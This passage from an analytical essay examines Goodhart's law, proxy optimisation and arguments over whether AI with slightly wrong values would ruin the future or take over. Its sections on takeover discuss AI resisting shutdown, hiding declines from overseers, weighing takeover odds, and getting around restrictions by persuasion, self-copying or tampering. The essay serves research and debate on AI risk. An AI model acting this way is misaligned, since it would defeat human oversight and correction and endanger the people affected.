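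Neth objects that the scheme requires measurements the designer doesn't have, which is why a proxy was needed. The designer has to know how much true value would change with each attribute in every state along the way. In the example, the first step requires knowing that well-being is high enough to trade some of it for revenue, but nobody could measure well-being.

The objection is right that the proof needs the sensitivities, but in practice a rough ranking might be enough. People can often tell what an organisation has been neglecting without being able to measure it, and a manager who shifts attention to whatever seems most neglected is using something like such a ranking. Neth accepts that changing the proxy sometimes helps. But anything that nobody notices stays out of every version of the proxy, so changing it works best for omissions that people recognise once they see the results.

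### Stopping when things get worse

Neth proposes a less demanding rule, "chill optimization". An agent optimises the best proxy available. If true value starts to fall, the agent stops, looks for a better proxy and tries again. The agent only needs to know whether things are getting better or worse.

The guarantee is weak because the process may stop well short of the best outcome, and may even leave true value lower than it started if it falls from the first step. The process does prevent a long decline, provided that people notice the decline and can stop the system.

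It can be hard to notice when optimising a proxy has started to do harm. A company that regularly surveys its users needs about 1,600 people in each survey to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of a tenth of a standard deviation in their satisfaction, at the usual level of statistical significance. The harm may also appear only after a delay. A short delay does little damage if quality falls as gradually as it did in Gao and colleagues' experiments with language models, but Pan and colleagues also found sudden collapses.

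Neth adds that true value may fall for unrelated reasons, such as a natural disaster, and stopping a useful system would then make things worse. Progress elsewhere can also hide the damage a system does, so a harmful system may be left running. A comparison group that the system doesn't affect would help with both problems, but no such group exists if the system affects everyone.

The second condition is that people can switch the system off. In public policy this depends mainly on laws and institutions, but an AI system might resist. Neth mentions some evidence that language models resist shutdown, though it is unclear how much of this is role-play. He argues that getting systems to accept shutdown is still probably easier than writing an ideal proxy for every situation. That seems right, but the rule is least dependable for a system capable enough to hide a decline or prevent a shutdown.

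### What restraint costs

Milder optimisation gives up value whenever the proxy is right. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* illustrates this with a system that draws a single sample of what a good person would do. The system is very unlikely to take over the world, and equally unlikely to solve problems in quantum chemistry, because both are rare under the base distribution. Asking for the plans of an extremely capable person helps with hard problems, but it changes the base distribution, and those plans may do more harm when they go wrong.

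The usual reply is that the value given up was never reliably available. The earlier example, in which the proxy overrates one candidate in 1,000 by 10 points, provides a rough test of this. The table compares taking the highest score among 10,000 candidates with picking at random from the top 1%.

| The proxy's errors | True value of the highest scorer | Average true value of a random pick from the top 1% |
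|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| Random | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Only on candidates worth less than −2 | −2 | 2.2 |

Restraint loses 1.2 if the proxy has no errors, but it gains 0.9 if the errors are random and 4.2 if they fall on bad candidates. Someone unsure whether the first or third row applies should take the highest scorer only if they are at least 78% sure that the proxy has no errors. If the uncertainty is between the first and second rows, 43% is enough. The reply is therefore strongest when errors tend to fall on bad outcomes. It can also be wrong, because with a million candidates and random errors, the highest scorer is worth 3.2 and restraint gives up real value.

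Competition is a harder objection to answer. A developer that optimises fully will score higher on the proxy, and customers and investors who see only the proxy will prefer its product. If the product then fails and the developer takes the losses, more cautious rivals may win, though they may not survive long enough if the failure comes late. If the failure harms everyone, a developer that holds back alone loses customers without removing the danger.

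## Judging the claim about the whole future

If competition keeps developers from holding back, the long-term result depends on what a system with slightly wrong values would do at full strength. Goodhart's law alone doesn't imply a nearly worthless future. The argument also needs these premises:

1. A powerful AI's values will differ at least slightly from human values.
2. When an optimiser searches hard enough, the outcome that slightly wrong values rank highest is no better by human values than an outcome picked at random.
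3. An outcome picked at random is worth almost nothing.
4. The AI will not set resources aside for what people want.
5. The AI will optimise for its values to the extreme.
6. The AI, or a group of such AIs, will gain lasting control of the future before people correct it.

Few people dispute that an AI's values will differ from human values, and Yudkowsky now expects more than a slight difference. Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* quotes him as saying that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, "does not go very hard on the old Fragility of Value thesis" because current methods are unlikely to get an AI's values that close to human ones. He expects an AI to get parts of human values roughly right on its training examples but to like best something its developers never intended, so refuting value fragility would not refute the book.

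### From the highest score to a random outcome

Extremal failure, applied to values themselves, is the reason for treating the AI's favourite outcome as random. As Carlsmith reconstructs the argument in *An even deeper atheism*, right and slightly wrong values stop being correlated once the search is wide enough. Ranking first by the wrong values is then no evidence about an outcome's true value, so the best estimate of that value is the average over all outcomes.

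The claim about the whole future depends on the correlation disappearing completely, and Carlsmith says someone still has to explain when and why that would happen. In the models in earlier sections, true value could return to the average, fall below it or mostly survive, depending on the kind of error. A slight error could therefore lead to a result no better than random, but doesn't guarantee it.

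Carlsmith also applies the argument to differences between people. Some of his friends would be happy with endless repetition of one perfect experience, or with life inside a convincing simulation, futures that Yudkowsky considers worthless. Two people who want to maximise pleasure might differ slightly about which pleasure is best, and each might then find the other's universe empty. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines that share a track through familiar territory and then separate. Utilitarians and religious believers both approve of giving to charity, but at the extreme the utilitarian system recommends filling the universe with rats on heroin, while the religious one recommends singing hymns forever inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

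This reasoning implies that people should distrust everyone, including themselves after a book has slightly changed their minds. Carlsmith rejects that conclusion. He thinks a great many people would produce a far better future than one full of paperclips, the standard example of a worthless goal. Anyone who agrees with him rejects the claim that every slight difference in values is ruinous, and has to say how large a difference is too large. AIs may well differ too much, since they differ from people much more than people differ from each other, but that is a claim about AIs that extremal failure alone doesn't establish.

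Paperclips are also a misleading example of a near miss, because developers train their systems to be helpful, harmless and honest. A system with a slightly odd idea of helpfulness or honesty is a more likely near miss. Carlsmith finds it much less clear how much optimisation it would take for such a system to behave very differently from one with the right ideas. Even a mild preference for paperclips leaves little that people value, but a slightly odd idea of honesty will usually lead to the same action as the ordinary one unless something searches hard for cases where they differ.

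### What an outcome picked at random is worth

Forethought argues on separate grounds that the best futures are a narrow target. *No Easy Eutopia* defines the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, and gives it a value of 1 and extinction a value of 0. A future is "mostly great" if its value is above 0.5, which makes it better than a coin flip between the two.

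By this standard, even a very attractive world might fall short. Forethought describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people at any one time, who are very happy and free to live almost as they like, with hardly any suffering among people or animals. Such a world might still miss most of the attainable value because it stays small, or because its people treat digital minds as property when those minds have moral claims. They might also be wrong about what makes a life go well. If only experience matters, the resources that support their rich lives of friendship and achievement might have produced far more bliss if used differently, though a universe of blissful machines may waste resources if other things matter too.

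Whether these failures are so costly depends on how value adds up, and Forethought works through the main possibilities.

| View of value | What a mostly great future requires |
|---|---|
| Value grows in proportion to resources | Using most of the accessible universe, for something close to the best possible purpose |
| The value of the whole universe has a ceiling | Much the same, because humanity's part is too small for the ceiling to matter |
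| What humanity adds has a low ceiling, and good and bad things count separately | Almost nothing bad anywhere |
| What humanity adds has a low ceiling, and bad things are subtracted from good ones first | Much less, so many futures qualify |

On the first view, a perfect civilisation that filled the Milky Way and stopped there would achieve about one 20-billionth of what was possible, because some 20 billion galaxies are within reach. Only the last view makes a great future easy to achieve, and Forethought finds it implausible. On that view, adding one happy solar system to a universe with a million galaxies of misery and just enough happiness to balance it would take that universe from worthless to mostly great.

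The requirement for "something close to the best possible purpose" has weaker support. It assumes that the best uses of resources are many times better than typical good ones. Forethought's evidence includes Bertrand Russell's remark that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy, though Forethought concedes this is probably hyperbole. It also cites a survey in which over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as the next. Neither shows how value varies across everything an advanced civilisation could build.

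Forethought's conclusion also differs from the premise it might seem to support. The conclusion covers futures in which nobody makes a serious, coordinated effort to reach the best outcome, whereas an AI with nearly right values would be making an effort in nearly the right direction. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* warns against inferring from this conclusion that great futures are unlikely. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them.

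A future with only a tiny fraction of the best feasible value need not be barren. A contributor to the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* says that our own world with all the harm removed might achieve no more than that. A barren future, such as a random arrangement of matter with nobody in it, would have zero value.

If great futures are that hard to reach, people might miss them too. In Forethought's model of five independent factors, the average future is worth about 3% of the maximum. If that figure described a future under human control, an AI that made the future worthless would destroy 3% of what was possible, since the other 97% would have been lost anyway. The harder great futures are to reach, the less of the total loss depends on whether AI values are slightly wrong.

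Carlsmith points out that people who care mainly about preventing suffering would be fairly content with a random outcome, such as a universe of rocks or paperclips, because most arrangements of matter don't suffer.

### Splitting the future 99 to 1

An AI might also use most of the universe for its own ends and leave the rest to people. Suppose 10²² stars are within reach (Forethought's figure), and the AI uses 99% of them for things that people find neither good nor bad, leaving 1% for human ends. The table shows the share of the maximum value that people would get, on three views of how value grows with the number of stars n. On the third view, one star system is enough for half of the maximum value.

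| Share for human ends | Value proportional to n | Value proportional to √n | Value n/(n + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | almost 100% |
| One millionth | 0.0001% | 0.1% | almost 100% |
| One trillionth | 0.0000000001% | 0.0001% | almost 100% |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Someone with the first view would call the 99-to-1 split a catastrophe, while someone with the third would hardly notice it. This fits Cross and colleagues' finite model, in which the more outcomes people regard as perfect, the more errors a proxy must contain to be catastrophic.

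The third column holds only if the AI's share is neutral. If bad things count separately from good ones and by the same formula, one star system of suffering anywhere in the AI's 99% would subtract half the maximum. So people whose values are easy to satisfy can still lose a great deal to an AI that is careless about suffering.

Someone unsure which column is right can't simply average them, because that assumes the views have the same amount at stake between extinction and the best feasible future. Under that assumption, equal credence in the first and third columns would make the 1% share worth about half the maximum. Forethought considers the assumption arbitrary and finds that the more plausible ways of comparing views give more weight to the view that value grows with resources.

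### Whether an AI would leave people anything

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI might well leave people a share of the future. He argued in a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?* that sparing humanity would take so few of a powerful AI's resources that even a tiny preference either way would outweigh what it gained by killing everyone. He estimated that a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to bring the chance of serious trouble from humans below one in a billion.

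He also thinks AI systems are fairly likely to have a tiny preference for people. Humans are the only intelligent minds anyone has observed, and he expects that they would collectively spend far more than a millionth of their resources on what weaker creatures want. AI systems learn from human writing and do better in training if people like how they behave. So anyone who is confident that AI systems will care a million times less than humans do needs an argument for it.

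A small weight on human ends doesn't necessarily produce a small share, though. The following calculation is not part of the exchange. Suppose an AI values its own ends in proportion to the stars it uses and gives human ends a weight of one trillionth.

- If it also values human ends in proportion to their stars, every star does about a trillion times more for its own ends. People get nothing.
- If it values human ends as n/(n + 1), the first star it gives to people adds half a trillionth to its total, and costs it only 10⁻²² of its own ends. It keeps giving until the next star would add less than it costs, which happens when (n + 1)² is about 10¹⁰. People get about 100,000 stars.

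The same tiny weight leads either to extinction or, on the third view of value, to nearly everything people could want, depending on whether the AI's concern for people has diminishing returns.

Yudkowsky and Soares object that this assumes the AI has the right kind of concern for people. In *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book, they distinguish an AI that has some humanlike values from one that has all human values at a low weight. Only the second would attend to people once it had satisfied its other values. They also expect an AI's preferences to interfere with each other. Even people who love nature might remove agonising parasites from it if they could, and an AI that wanted to preserve humanity might likewise want to alter it.

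They list ways an AI could care about people that would go badly. It might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s forever, or count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. They offer these as illustrations, not predictions, and expect that things will never get that far.

Christiano replied to Soares that ordinary kindness includes noticing when someone hates your help and trying something else. An AI wouldn't need a perfect theory of human preferences to see that people don't want it to kill them. This seems right about murder, but less so about slower harms that people accept at each step. In response, Soares moved a little towards thinking that an AI might keep the people who already exist but warp them in a direction it preferred.

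Kindness may not be enough to save people either. Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50%. A comment in *1/trillion kindness seems to directly imply a small utopia* lists several ways this could happen even if the AIs cared slightly about people, such as a war during the takeover or a failure to coordinate on sparing anyone.

The exchange is mainly about whether people survive. If value grows with resources, leaving people a trillionth of the universe is still a nearly total loss, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that even a millionth would be a tragedy on a cosmic scale. Christiano's argument therefore counts against value fragility only for people whose values can be satisfied with few resources.

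### Whether capable agents must go to extremes

Pessimists usually assume that a highly capable agent has a fixed utility function, cares only about outcomes, and always gains from more resources. Carlsmith doubts that capability implies any of this. For example, an AI might get 99% of what it wants from one planet and need the galaxies only for the last 1%.

According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an AI with many different preferences will probably have at least one that it can never fully satisfy, and so will always want more. If each preference independently had a 1% chance of being impossible to satisfy fully, an AI with 100 preferences would have a 63% chance of having at least one. But as Carlsmith objects, this shows only that the AI would gain something from taking over. The gain might be too small to outweigh the risk of failure, or the AI's own reluctance to do what a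 takeover requires.

Suppose a successful takeover is worth 1 to the AI, a failed one is worth 0, and a future under human control is worth h. With no other reasons on either side, the AI should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above h. At h = 0.99 it would have to be almost certain of winning, but at h = 0.01 a 2% chance would be enough. If value fragility applies in both directions, slightly different values make each side's best future worthless to the other, and h is close to zero. Carlsmith suggests that credible promises to share power with AI systems could raise h. Such promises wouldn't deter an AI that could take over without risk, since even at h = 0.99 it would gain the remaining 0.01.

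His larger objection is that developers don't need an AI whose favourite future is good. He accepts for the sake of argument that slightly wrong long-term goals lead to a roughly valueless world if the AI optimises them extremely hard. But he wants AI systems that follow instructions and refuse to seize power, and he thinks this aim tolerates more error. Such a system would reject dishonest actions and choose among the rest on other grounds, rather than search for the most honest action possible. Similarly, recognising a cat in an unfamiliar photograph takes a less exact concept of a cat than producing the most catlike image possible.

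Carlsmith calls a slightly wrong concept of honesty "schmonesty". A system that filtered its actions by schmonesty might behave safely in every situation it actually met, just as two people can trust each other while disagreeing about strange hypothetical cases. He knows of no argument that a slightly wrong filter would usually fail catastrophically.

The difficulty comes when the same system also pursues a long-term goal, such as making money for its owner over ten years. It then searches for profitable plans that pass the filter, and if the filter mistakenly passes some harmful plans that are more profitable, the search favours them. Carlsmith recognises this problem and relies partly on limiting what systems can do. His case is therefore much stronger for systems of intermediate capability than for a superintelligence with countless ways to get what it wants.

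### Many agents with different values

A future with many powerful agents may be no safer than one with a single ruler. If the agents divide up the universe and each optimises its own part, the result could be some galaxies of paperclips, some of staples and some of drawing pins, which people would find no better than paperclips everywhere. The agents might also bargain until they acted like one agent with mixed values.

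Having many agents does help if some of them might have good enough values. Suppose each AI has a 1% chance of having such values, and compare one AI that controls everything with 100 AIs that share control equally.

| | One AI | 100 AIs with independent values |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one has good enough values | 1% | 63% |
| Expected share of resources used well | 1% | 1% |

If value is proportional to resources, dividing control doesn't change the expected value. If a hundredth of the universe is almost as good as all of it, dividing control raises the expected value from 1% to about 63% of the maximum, provided the other AIs do nothing terrible. The chances would be far from independent if developers trained all the AIs in similar ways. If the AIs had identical values, the advantage would disappear.

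Another hope is that agents who have to live together will restrain each other. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay about value fragility described an entirely selfish person. The rest of the world has different values and billions of times more power, but it doesn't kill him and take his property, because laws and moral norms protect him. So large differences in values and power don't always lead to dispossession. The example is weaker evidence about AIs, because the selfish person's neighbours depend on the same laws for their own protection, while AIs could have laws that protected only each other. Carlsmith partly shares the intuition that a balance of power would help, but hasn't found a convincing explanation of why the result would be good for someone whose values none of the agents shared.

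### How fast people can correct the error

All of this assumes that the AI's values stay fixed. Grace argues that if AI systems gradually become a large part of how the world works, the outcome depends on how fast people can correct them compared with how fast they gain influence. The world already has many powerful things with somewhat wrong aims, such as corporations and political movements, and laws and social pressure continually restrain them. She doesn't find it obvious that imperfect AI systems would be worse.

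As a simple model, suppose AI systems control 1% of important decisions now and their influence doubles every year. They would control half of those decisions after about five and a half years. If people halve the error in the systems' values every two years, about a seventh of the original error is left by then. If they halve it every six months, about one part in 2,500 is left. If people then lose the ability to make corrections, the remaining error becomes permanent.

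A seventh of the original error is tolerable if it consists of slightly wrong weights, because most of the value then survives. But people can correct only the errors they can see. Ordinary tests barely revealed the reward-seeking that Anthropic researchers had deliberately produced in a model, and an error of that kind might not shrink at all while influence grew. Grace's comparison is right for a gradual transition, but it isn't reassuring if one system takes over suddenly. She agrees that imperfect values would then be a big problem, though not obviously one that would destroy all value.

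### What a model would need to test the claim

Nobody can safely test by experiment whether extreme optimisation would end humanity. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, therefore asked what a theoretical model would need to include. Their hypothesis, the weak version of *Extinction-level Goodhart's Law*, is that pursuing virtually any goal specification to the extreme will result in human extinction. They call it weak because it doesn't specify how much optimisation is needed, and they take no position on whether it is true.

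They compare the problem to a dispute about whether a rocket will hit the Moon. If a critic says the rocket will miss because the Moon moves, a model with a stationary Moon can't settle the dispute, however precise it is otherwise. They then take a typical argument for extinction and derive a requirement from each step.

| Step in the argument | What a model must include |
|---|---|
| Any attempt to specify human values will be imperfect | Concepts such as "human" and "happy" that are not basic elements of the model |
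| A wrong goal gives the AI reasons to disrupt its surroundings | An environment in which the AI can change or dismantle almost anything |
| Extreme disruption would kill everyone | Outcomes that represent human extinction |
| A powerful enough AI will get around restrictions | At least one way to do so, such as persuading other agents, copying itself, tampering with the restrictions or using effects its designers didn't know about |

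The model's designers must also have tried to make it reasonably accurate. For a rigorous answer, experts must be able to find strategies for the AI and prove that they are nearly optimal. They can do this for some versions of poker, but not for the real world.

The railway junction and the content feed don't meet these requirements, so they can't test the argument for extinction. Both models represent human values directly as numbers, and neither includes restrictions for the system to get around. They can still refute a claim about every slight error, because one counterexample is enough.

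Kovarik and colleagues note that each requirement makes a model more complicated, so a model that met them all might be too complex for anyone to solve. Experiments would need increasingly powerful AI, which adds to the danger if the danger is real. They conclude that extinction from AI might be "invisible to existing scientific methods". They leave open the possibility of dividing the question into parts that simpler models could handle, but the parts would have to be fairly independent, and some don't seem to be. For example, an AI's ability to get around restrictions affects both how much it can optimise and whether people can still correct its values.
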